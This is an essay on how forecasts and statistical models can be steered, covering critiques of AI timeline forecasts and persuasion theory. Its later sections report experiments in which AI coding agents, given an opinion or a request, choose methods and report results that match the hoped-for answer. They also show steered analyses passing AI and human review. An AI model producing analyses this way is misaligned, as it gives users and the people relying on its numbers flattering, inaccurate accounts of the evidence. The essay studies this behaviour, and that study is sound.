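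Their main argument was that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because no task that a human could finish would be too long for it. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon has to reach infinity at some finite point, which an exponential never does. They also argued that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

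This is a decent argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards, if such an AI is possible. It is much weaker evidence about when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the forecast for the next few years depends on both. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard each doubling would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. They suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because he found nothing better that was equally simple, but he lowered the central estimate of the reduction in time per doubling from 10% to 8%. In the simple calculation above, that change alone increases the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56.

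The forecasters had a good answer to the nanosecond example. If the ease of doubling the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is, then an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. Changing the horizon but not the doubling time produces a combination they never meant to defend.

Fixing one small structural error in the code moved the median date nine months later. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code interpolated between those two numbers on a logarithmic scale, which gives a speedup of 3.1 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, on that scale, which gives 1.9. Both paths have the same endpoints, so nobody reading the list of parameters would see a difference. Together with other corrections,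 many of which came from another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader, a forecaster who had experimented with the code, described setting the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero. Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out such growth but accepted the rest of the model would still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that titotal had demanded too close a match with past data in several places.

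A commenter under the critique came closest to accusing the forecasters of steering the model, writing that its technical details looked like free parameters tuned to fit their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but "probably implicitly did to some extent", and agreed that so many free parameters were a reason for distrust. He added that the modelling had also changed the forecasters' minds, and that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his date later largely because of it. That counts against the accusation, since a model that only reproduced the forecasters' prior views wouldn't have changed them.

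The later revisions moved the forecast dates first later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the two earlier structures with a single new one, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed smaller research speedups along the way. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought that the time horizon was doubling every 4 and 4.5 months respectively, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one, because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

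In August 2026, the forecasters changed the model's structure. Until then, it had used only time horizons to estimate how capable an AI must be to automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they explained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation and that people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. They added a method based on the leading AI company's revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up that company's programmers. They also announced a change of scope, saying that from then on the forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down.

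The preferred method still depends on the choice of functional form. In its simplest version, Kokotajlo puts today's speedup at 2 times, has the part above 1 double every five months, and requires a speedup of 20 times, which takes 21 months. If the whole speedup grew exponentially instead, from the same level and at the same current pace, it would double every ten months and take 33 months. The forecasters think full automation is a much clearer endpoint for a programming speedup than for a time horizon. That is a real improvement, but the forecast still changes by a year depending on whether exponential growth applies to the whole speedup or only to the part above 1.

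In an unusual disclosure, the forecasters say in the update that they tried not to look at the results while setting their parameters, but may have been biased anyway. Lifland made one exception, having seen the output of the simple speedup model before setting his values for it. Kokotajlo was more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. That agreement calls for some caution, because one person with one view of AI progress set the parameters for all three, and the methods share the same projections of computing power and research. Still, the update lets readers see what changed and why.

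### Ten stages to transformative AI

The other dispute concerns a forecast at the opposite extreme. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten things that would all have to happen, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities.

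| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Industry massively expands chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
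| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Seven of the ten stages have a probability of at least 50%, but the product of all ten probabilities is 1 in 250. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, had earlier named this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver gave Trump about an even chance of clearing each hurdle and arrived at 2%.

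Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is correct when each one is conditional on the earlier stages having gone well. Yudkowsky's objection is that people rarely manage to imagine this. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one, and that each of ten stages has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. At the outset, every stage has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The true chance of passing all ten is 17%, because success at the first stage is evidence that the problem is easy. That raises the chance of success to 75% at the second stage, 84% at the third, and nearly 90% at the later ones. A forecaster who uses 60% for every stage therefore underestimates the total almost thirtyfold, though no single number looks wrong.

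He also thought that people avoid assigning probabilities close to 100%, so each added stage lowers the overall probability, and that a list of necessary stages leaves out other routes to the same end. Three independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 49% chance that at least one works. A modeller tends to get a low number by listing only necessary stages and a high one by listing only alternative routes.

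Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated part of this. They described every estimate as conditional on the earlier stages, so it isn't fair to say they committed the plain form of the fallacy, which is multiplying unconditional probabilities. They also argued that getting the total above 10% would take probabilities that seemed unreasonably high. The ten stages would have to average about 79%, and theirs average 58%. Whether they raised the later estimates enough to account for success at the earlier stages is a matter of judgement that can't be settled from the table.

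Kokotajlo disagreed with one of the inputs. In the response to titotal, he recalled that Sanders's forecast had put the computing cost of running a transformative AI 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He thought this was far too high and said so, and he described the exchange as productive and pleasant. The stage for the cost of running the AI has the lowest probability of the ten, at 16%. But even if Kokotajlo's objection made that stage certain, the total probability would rise only to 2.5% if the other nine stayed the same.

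The answer also depends on the scope of the question. The last five stages of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's model concern events that could derail progress, and they put the chance of avoiding all five at 38%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 assume that governments don't slow AI down, which leaves out at least the first of these events. Removing all five stages from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's model would raise their answer from 0.4% to 1.1% without changing any of their beliefs about the technology.

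## Why agreement with past data does not expose a steered model

A reviewer can also compare a model with what has already happened. Suppose the town has kept records for fifty years and had one flood. If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of exactly one flood in fifty years is

50 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁹

| Yearly flood probability | Benefit-cost ratio | Chance of one flood in 50 years | Chance of no flood in the next 10 |
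|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.82 | 0.363 | 0.85 |
| 2% | 1.03 | 0.372 | 0.82 |
| 2.5% | 1.29 | 0.362 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 5.16 | 0.029 | 0.35 |

The record is evidence against a large exaggeration, since one flood in fifty years is thirteen times as likely at an annual flood probability of 2% as at 10%. But it can't distinguish 1.6% from 2.5%, although the ratio is 56% higher at the second value. The town would typically need more than a thousand years of records for the evidence to favour the correct value by ten to one.

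The flood count also gives no information about the discount rate, the life of the wall or the cost of maintaining it, so the high and low versions of the barrier, with ratios of 2.06 and 0.51, pass this test equally well.

### Persuading someone with a model

Economists have a theory of how an interested party can exploit this. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, consider a persuader and a receiver who both know the same data. The persuader can't hide or invent any of it, only propose a way to read it. The receiver already has a default reading and switches if the new one makes the data at least as likely:

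Pr(data | proposed model) ≥ Pr(data | default model)

Each side is an average over the possible states of the world, weighted by how likely the receiver thought each state was before seeing the data. In symbols, Pr(h | m) = Σ π(h | ω, m) × μ₀(ω), where h is the data, m the model, ω a state and μ₀ the receiver's prior belief.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially treats every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely and, by default, assumes that all five companies had the same chance. The probability of this exact record is then 1/60, or 1.7%, and the sixth company has a 57% chance of succeeding. The persuader proposes that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies are relevant to the forecast. The probability of the record becomes 1/3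 × 1/4, or 8.3%, and the forecast rises to 80%. The investor adopts the persuader's explanation because it makes the record five times as likely, even though the default is true.

The same technique works in the barrier example. Suppose the town's one flood came within the last ten years. The adviser claims that new building upstream changed the river ten years ago, raising the yearly probability of a flood from 0.5% to 5%. This assumption makes the exact record about three and a half times as likely as a constant 2% does, and it raises the ratio to 2.58. Standard statistical penalties for extra parameters would cancel this gain in likelihood, but a reviewer would apply them only after realising that the adviser chose the date and both rates already knowing about the flood.

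### What persuaders can and can't achieve

There is a limit to what a persuader can do this way. However flexible the proposed model, the receiver's new belief in any state can't exceed

prior belief / Pr(data | default model)

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a broker selling an investment fund. The client thinks 20% of such funds are good, and the default reading gives the fund's high past returns a probability of 35%. The broker can raise the client's belief that this fund is good to 57% at most. If the client had started at 10%, the maximum would be 33%, and no reading of the returns could persuade a client who invests only at 50% or above. A claim that high returns prove a fund is good fails because high returns could then be no more common than good funds, so their probability would be at most 20%, which fits the fund's record worse than the default reading does.

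The ceiling is much higher when the default model explains the data badly. An investor willing to consider any reading of the entrepreneur's record could end up with a forecast of 99%. More data can raise the ceiling further, because any long and detailed record is improbable under a model that admits randomness. Extra data constrain the persuader only if the receiver accepts a single interpretation of them.

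Asking a second adviser with the opposite interest may not help much. Each adviser gains by fitting the past better than the other, and the best fit comes from a model in which the past was inevitable whatever the state of the world. Such a model gives the investor no reason to change their mind. If one adviser wants the investment and the other opposes it, the theory predicts that the investor will return to the 50% they believed before seeing any data. An honest adviser is also at a disadvantage, because in the true model some of the past is usually due to luck. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that an honest adviser who instead supports the correct forecast with an overfitted model can limit the rival to a forecast of 76%.

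*Causal Persuasion* (2026) is more optimistic about competition where rivals can refute a specific causal link. A contest over fit could go on forever if both sides kept finding new evidence, but a receiver never returns to a debunked story. If someone always benefits from exposing the next false link, only the true model remains. In the barrier dispute, looking up when the upstream houses were built would be more useful to an opponent than offering a rival curve.

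The theory assumes a rather naive receiver, who ignores the persuader's motives and freedom to choose a model after seeing the data. According to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, requiring a better fit from advisers with a known interest doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes the receiver less responsive to sound interpretations of the data. The theory also requires the persuader to be better than the receiver at inventing models. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation needed to find a persuasive message as a main source of difficulty, but an AI that can run a thousand barrier models in under a second can do that computation with little difficulty.

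### Tests of the theory

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with 720 people recruited online, half as advisers and half as investors. Each pair saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company, which had changed its chief executive once at an unknown date. The adviser sent the investor a story that gave the year of the change and the company's chance of success before and after it. Only the chance of success after the change mattered to the investor. A third of the advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate.

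Investors' estimates moved in the direction their advisers wanted, even when both knew that the adviser had no extra information. Advisers who wanted a high estimate overstated the current executive's chance of success and understated the previous one's, which helped the story fit the record. These untrained advisers worked out for themselves how to compensate for a distortion in one parameter by distorting another.

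In a further test, investors chose between a human adviser's story and one from a computer. Barron and Fries kept the computer's claim about the current executive fixed and varied only how well the rest of its story fitted the data. A better fit made investors 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story. This is good evidence that fit matters, but the effect is much smaller than it would be if investors always chose the better-fitting story. Even when the computer's story described the exact process that had generated the data, investors chose the human's story 49% of the time. Some of the human advisers were paid for accuracy, so not all of these choices favored a biased story. Three changes meant to protect investors, including having them judge the data before hearing the advice, failed to bring the average investor closer to the truth.

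In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) ran an experiment with no persuader. Participants saw a ball drawn from one of two bags and estimated the chance that it was bag A. They were given two models of the bags' contents, each equally likely to be correct, and the right inference from each. The best answer weights both models by how well they explain the draw, but only 8% of answers did so. The most common approach, used in a third of answers, was to adopt the better-fitting model and ignore the other.

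Someone who always adopts the better-fitting model can move toward the same conclusion whatever the evidence turns out to be. In one of their illustrations, two bags each hold six balls, all purple or orange. Under the first model, bag A has one purple ball and bag B has three. Under the second, bag A has five and bag B has one. If a ball drawn from one of the bags is purple, the second model fits better and implies an 83% chance that it came from bag A. If it is orange, the first model fits better and implies 63%. Either colour makes the person more confident of bag A. In about half of the participants' pairs of answers, both colours moved the estimate in the same direction. Aina has extended the theory to a persuader who must supply the models before knowing what the receiver will see, and who may supply several. A prediction made in advance is therefore a weak safeguard if the adviser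 can make two and let the user keep the one that fits.

People also misread data with no motive to mislead. Charles and Kendall (2025) asked participants to study a dataset and advise others. Many mistook correlation for causation and passed the error on. Expertise doesn't fully prevent this, since expert reviewers have approved opposing analyses of the same data.

All of this assumes that the adviser takes the data as given, but an AI adviser often chooses the examples too. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with a chatbot's help. The rule was that all three were even, and everyone began with 2-4-6. When the chatbot showed even-number sequences chosen without regard to the user's guess, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% when it behaved as it ordinarily does. More people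 dropped out of the first group before the end, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the gap is large. Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that a perfectly rational user grows more confident without getting nearer the truth if the examples come from the user's own hypothesis and the user doesn't know it. A mayor who sees three towns where the adviser's flood model worked should ask how the adviser picked them.

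### Equifinality and chameleons

Different models can reproduce the same observations about equally well, a problem environmental modellers call equifinality. The hydrologist Keith Beven brought the term into the study of rivers. A river model might need values for how much water the soil holds, how quickly it drains and how much evaporates. The modeller adjusts these until the model reproduces the measured flow, but an error in one can offset an error in another. One model may lose too much water to evaporation and another too much to deep groundwater, and both can match the measured flow. Their predictions for a long drought may still differ.

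Beven and Andrew Binley responded with a method that runs a model with thousands of randomly chosen parameter sets, rejects those that match the record poorly, and uses the rest to forecast. The spread of forecasts shows how much uncertainty remains after the model is compared with the record. If an adviser presents only the acceptable set that gives the preferred forecast, its good fit might reassure a reviewer who should ask how many other sets fit equally well.

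Past data can also fail to show which structure a model should have. A decade of ordinary damage records wasn't enough to distinguish between the barrier's two growth curves, and past measurements gave some support to all six of titotal's curves for AI progress.

The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer is concerned with models whose assumptions nobody examines closely because the conclusions are useful. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model a chameleon if its links to the real world are doubtful but people apply its conclusions there anyway. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, explains that a chameleon begins as a "bookshelf model", with assumptions just plausible enough not to be dismissed out of hand. It can be a harmless way to explore an idea. It becomes a chameleon when somebody cites its conclusion in a policy debate and, if challenged on the assumptions, falls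 back on saying that it is only a model. Pfleiderer calls steering a model through its assumptions "theoretical cherry picking".

Pfleiderer mainly argues against the view, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, that one should judge a model by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. He also rejects the idea that competing models deserve equal standing until a definitive test has been done. Under that idea, the town would have to treat the 0.51 and 2.06 models of the flood barrier as equals when it votes, because a definitive test could take centuries.

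Friedman's side can reasonably reply that every useful model contains false assumptions. A flood model might assume the same flood probability each year, which isn't exactly true of any river. But a false assumption matters much more when the conclusion depends on it, and a reviewer can test this by changing the assumption and rerunning the model. If the barrier is worth building only when damage grows exponentially for fifty years, the reviewer should ask what evidence supports that growth, even if the curve fits the past ten years well.

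### When data do help

A test is much stronger when the adviser couldn't have used the result to choose the model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of Jim Collins's *Good to Great* (2001). The book picked out 11 companies that had outperformed the stock market for fifteen years and looked for what they had in common. When the book came out, a model in which the companies had truly changed explained their returns eight times better than one in which they had been lucky. Adding nearly twenty years of later returns, which were slightly below average, made the first model 25% less likely than the second. The new data removed almost all the support for the claim that the companies had changed, but fell far short of proving that they had been lucky. Collins replied that good habits are no less valid because a company later drops them, and the book was still a bestseller in 2016–17.

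Reviewers can test a forecast without waiting for new data by holding back part of the existing record. They give the adviser the rest, ask for a forecast of the missing part, and compare the forecast with the held-back data. This works only while that data stays hidden. An adviser who sees it can discard the models that don't fit and search the rest for one that gives the desired conclusion. If the record is published, an AI adviser's training data may already include it. Data of a different kind can also help. Groundwater measurements might rule out one of the two river models when more years of flow data would not.

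Predictions made before the event avoid the problem of hidden data, provided the adviser commits to one model in advance and can't replace it afterwards. They are most informative when they are numerous and resolve soon. A forecaster who estimates the chance of rain every day has a few hundred results within a year, enough to show whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance.

The barrier offers nothing comparable. Ten years without a flood would be unsurprising whether the annual flood probability was 1.6% or 2.5%, and by then the town would have built the barrier or dropped the plan. Combining the records of a hundred similar towns would supply a thousand years of data in a decade, but these would be less informative than a thousand independent years because one storm can flood many towns at once. Somebody would also have to decide which towns count as similar. The records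 would help estimate the flood probability, but they would not show how the town should value money in 2070. A one-off estimate such as the social cost of carbon has no similar cases to combine.

The town could instead rely on the adviser's record on questions that resolve sooner, such as next month's river levels. That record is useful evidence of skill, but a strategic adviser could forecast river levels honestly for years and still steer the estimate for the barrier.

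## What experiments show about AI analysts

The town in the barrier example sees one adviser and one spreadsheet, but a researcher can give the same data and question to dozens of copies of an AI analyst, vary a few words between groups about the answer somebody hopes for, and compare the results. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. Several teams have run such experiments on AI systems that write and run their own code. Nearly all the tasks are regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors fixed.

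### Telling the analyst what to show

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, created artificial data so that they would know the right answer. The data cover five years of monthly prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. By the end, the merger had raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity care and 7% in emergency rooms. It had no effect in three other departments, so the average rise was about 4.2%. Because the increases built up over many months, an analyst who pools every department and every month after the merger finds a rise of only about 2%, which is in the right direction but misses most of the variation across departments and over time.

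Allen and Peterson gave three versions of a request to 14 AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the neutral version, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they don't. Each model received each version 30 times, except Google's models, which received it 15 times because they cost far more to run. Allen and Peterson then repeated the test with the hospitals relabelled as shops and got much the same results. The two tests produced 2,160 responses in total.

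The most accurate models under the neutral wording were often those that shifted most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show there were none. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable than older ones.

Allen and Peterson suggest that the same abilities cause both. An analyst who knows several methods, rather than just one, can pick whichever gives the welcome answer. A model that is good at working out what a user means may also be good at noticing what the user hopes to find. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and its measure of stability gives some reason for caution.

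The stability score is based on how far a model's estimate falls when the user wants to show no effect, as a fraction of its neutral estimate. If the estimate is 2% under neutral wording and 0.5% under pressure, it has fallen by three-quarters. But if a model wrongly finds no effect under neutral wording, its estimate cannot fall any further, so the model can look perfectly stable. This could explain some of the link between accuracy and instability.

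The experiment also counts any response that concludes "no effect" as an estimate of zero. Suppose a model's regression gives 1.8% in all 30 runs, but under pressure the model dismisses the effect as negligible in half of them. Its average falls to 0.9%, although no regression has changed. The model still misleads the user in those runs, but by misinterpreting its result, and the published averages don't separate this failure from changes to the regression itself.

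The wording does seem to have affected the choice of method. The right way to treat these data is to allow for the gradual build-up of the price rises, but very few analyses did. Those that did came disproportionately from the leading models when the user wanted to show an increase. Allowing for the build-up can make the increase look larger, so the models sometimes chose a better method because it favoured the result the user wanted.

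Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful analyst can present the findings sympathetically without changing them. They are answering the objection that a user who says "I want to show" has asked for advocacy, and that the models only did what was asked. Their answer seems right for anyone who is going to rely on the number, and it matters even more if the number then goes to someone who never saw the request.

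### Giving the analyst an opinion

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent an opinion and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result.

The researchers' main question was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. The data come from an international survey of about 152,000 people between 1985 and 2016. Half of the agents had a system prompt, the standing instructions that an AI receives before any request, describing them as scientists who wanted tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for welfare. The other half were described as holding the opposite views. The researchers used the same design for three more questions: whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body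 weight. They ran 20 agents on each side of each question, all using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the model Sonnet 4.6.

The agents' findings tended to match their opinions. The two sides estimated how welfare support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, and their estimates differed by an average of 2.0 points. In an earlier project, 42 teams of human researchers with a known leaning analysed the same survey, and the gap between their two sides was 2.8 points. The agents reproduced 72% of that gap. On the other questions, agents that liked coffee found more benefit from it, and agents that believed in an effect of social media or gut bacteria found a larger one than sceptical agents did.

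Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still differed by 0.8 points. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the data no longer contained a real effect. The gap also persisted when the researchers used OpenAI's agent Codex instead of Claude Code, and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

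The agents' results looked more certain than the humans' did. Researchers often divide an estimate by its standard error, a measure of its likely random error, and treat a result above about 2 or below about −2 as statistically significant. On this scale, the gap between the two groups of agents was 5.7, compared with only 0.6 between the human groups. A reader comparing one report from each group of agents would often have seen two conflicting findings that both looked certain, while the human reports would have looked more tentative.

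### How the gap grew

Researchers who study human analysts usually have only the final reports to work with, but Miao and colleagues logged everything their AI agents did. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, reviewing its earlier results before planning the next round. It then chose one of the 100 models as its main finding.

In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened steadily over later rounds as the agents explored different kinds of model. It widened again at the end because agents reported models that were closer to their assigned beliefs than their average model from the last round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the final gap on every question.

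In one example from the logs, two agents on opposite sides ran almost the same simple regression, and both found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the result probably reflected other differences between countries, and planned to compare each country only with itself over time.

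The pro-immigration agent's objection was a good one that many statisticians would have raised. Across all the models the researchers later collected on this question, comparing each country with itself made a negative result more likely, which worked against the answer the agent favoured. But the objection kept the agent searching. An analyst that looks for problems only in unwelcome results will tend to finish on a welcome one, even if every problem it raises is real.

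Some choices did favour one side. Analysts can measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the rate of arrivals. Measuring arrivals raised the odds of a positive result about fivefold, and measuring foreign-born residents cut them to about a ninth. The pro-immigration agents had roughly twice the odds of using arrivals. Both measures are standard, so nobody reading one of their reports would find the choice odd.

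The design forced some of the selection, because every agent had to name a single main finding and couldn't report the whole range or an average. This is much like an adviser handing over one spreadsheet, but an agent allowed to report all 100 results would have had less opportunity to mislead.

A complete run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a user who disliked the first answer could buy ten more runs for about $17.

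### The same survey, with less effect

In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues used the same survey to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under three conditions. The default prompt did not suggest an answer. The second described the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. In the third condition, they asked the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

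The agents chose how many models to run. The table gives the number of runs that ended with a verdict in favour of the hypothesis and the average share of each run's models that gave a statistically significant result for or against it.

| Agent and prompt | Verdicts in favour | Significant results in favour | Significant results against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | 2 of 20 | 18.7% | 3.8% |
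| Claude Code, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 18.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, asked to favour the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Codex, default | 3 of 20 | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| Codex, stated belief | 4 of 20 | 26.5% | 9.7% |
| Codex, asked to favour the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 24.7% | 5.0% |

The stated belief had little visible effect. The request to favour the hypothesis changed Claude Code's verdicts greatly but its estimates only slightly. Most of its models still gave no significant result, but it wrote in 18 of the 20 conclusions that the hypothesis was supported.

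The plans and conclusions help to explain the effect of asking Claude Code to favour the hypothesis. Under the default prompt, it often wrote down in advance what would count as support, for instance that at least four of six survey questions had to show a significant negative effect. Ten of the 20 default conclusions quoted such a rule, compared with only two after the request to favour the hypothesis. Twelve of the plans in that condition contained no explicit rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. In another run, the agent settled on a rule after seeing the results and counted 16 of 18 estimates in the predicted direction as support, whether or not they were significant.

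Codex's verdict mostly stayed the same. Its share of significant positive results fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Positive results count against the hypothesis, so a steered search would also produce fewer of them. The drop is therefore weak evidence for Alizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that the request didn't steer Codex's choice of models. It could also be chance, since the margins of error overlap.

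The prompt behind Claude Code's 18 verdicts asked for supportive results, and the agent supplied them. Alizadeh and colleagues warn against reading this as deliberate deception and suggest that it may reflect ordinary instruction-following. The person who wrote the prompt knows how the verdicts came about, but a reader who receives the conclusion without the prompt could be misled.

### Asking openly for a search

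*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a much larger comparison between opinions and instructions to search. It covers 4,946 runs from four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. The agents worked on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI help makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely. All agents given the same question had to estimate the same quantity.

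The prompts came in five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. Another asked the agent to find supporting analyses within conventional practice, and the last openly encouraged p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher with the prompt that encouraged p-hacking than with the most sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Bertran and colleagues conclude that actively searching for support shifts results far more than a prior belief does.

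In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested how the two agents respond to pressure for a significant result, using 640 sessions on four studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused openly improper requests, but a prompt that presented the search for a significant result as legitimate reporting of uncertainty could lead them to produce inflated estimates. According to Miao and colleagues, both this paper and Bertran's found that explicit prompting could inflate the results, while a hint about the desired direction made only a modest difference.

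Refusals of this sort are a limited safeguard because honest and dishonest analysts need to run many of the same calculations. Trying many specifications is good practice if the analyst reports the whole range of estimates, but it is steering if they report only the largest. An agent can't always tell from the request which the user intends, and a user who wants the largest estimate can ask for the range and discard the rest.

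### Why opinions mattered more in one experiment

Miao and colleagues found that an opinion was enough to make AI analysts produce opposing findings. Alizadeh's and Bertran's teams found that an opinion had little effect. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things and differed in how strongly they pushed the AI analysts.

Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every model that an agent ran, while Miao and colleagues compared only the model that each agent chose to report. If an agent runs 50 models and selects the most favourable to report, the average of the 50 can be the same as an unbiased agent's even though the reported number is far from that average. This difference in method accounts for some of the disagreement, but not all of it, since the models from the later rounds of Miao's experiment had also diverged.

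The comparisons also differ. Miao and colleagues compared the results under two opposite opinions, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared the results under one opinion with the results under none. If an opinion moves the result by the same amount in either direction, the first difference is twice the second.

Miao's experiment gave its agents stronger opinions than Alizadeh's did. Alizadeh's prompt stated the belief in a sentence at the start. Miao's added that the agent approached empirical work from this perspective and trusted its own judgement about which findings were most credible. It also instructed the agent to recall its perspective at the start of each of the ten rounds. Miao and colleagues describe this as priming with a belief alone, which somewhat understates it. The agents had no instruction to reach a particular answer, but they had repeated reminders of their belief and some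 licence to act on it. Miao and colleagues didn't test a version without the reminders, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the reminders caused.

Alizadeh and colleagues could also have missed a real effect. Claude Code gave supportive verdicts in 2 of 20 runs without a stated belief and in 5 of 20 with one. That difference might easily be chance, but reliably detecting a true rise from 10% to 25% would take about 100 runs in each group.

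Sample size is a poor explanation for the modest effect Bertran and colleagues found, because they had far more runs than Miao. They told every agent which quantity to estimate, which removes an important choice, but Miao's gap persisted when the agents in that study were told too. A likelier reason seems to be that Bertran's agents did not have to complete ten rounds with reminders, as Miao's did. Bertran's prompts also concerned the plausibility of a hypothesis, while Miao's immigration agents were given a whole political outlook.

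The effect also depended on the agent. When given the same request to favour the hypothesis, Claude Code changed its verdict in most runs and Codex in few. Developers could therefore train agents to resist such requests, but users can't assume that a result for one agent holds for another, or for the next version of the same agent. AI companies have already replaced most of the models in these experiments.

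Strong evidence shows that an explicit request can steer an AI analyst. Several teams found this with different data and models, although some agents resisted. The evidence that an opinion alone can steer one is also good, but it comes from one set-up, in which the agent had many attempts and frequent reminders. A user could plausibly create the same conditions by working with an agent for an afternoon, reacting to each result and asking for another version.

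### What the reviewers passed

Most of the analyses in Miao's experiment looked sound to reviewers. GPT-5.4, an AI reviewer from a different company, passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%) and was no more likely to fail one side than the other. The gaps described above come only from reports that passed. The researchers also gave 40 of the analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, three for each analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

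These are high pass rates for pairs of groups that contradict each other. However, the reviewers judged only whether a competent researcher could defend the model, based on a summary of its data, variables and method. They were instructed not to treat a different choice as a mistake. They weren't asked whether the author had been aiming for a result, and they didn't see the other 99 models. So the steered analyses passed as competent work, but the reviews didn't test whether experts could detect steering if they looked for it.

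Before the final review, another AI agent checked each report for errors and repaired its statistical tests where necessary. This makes the experiment more realistic, because an adviser could easily do the same. However, the first drafts might have passed the review less often.

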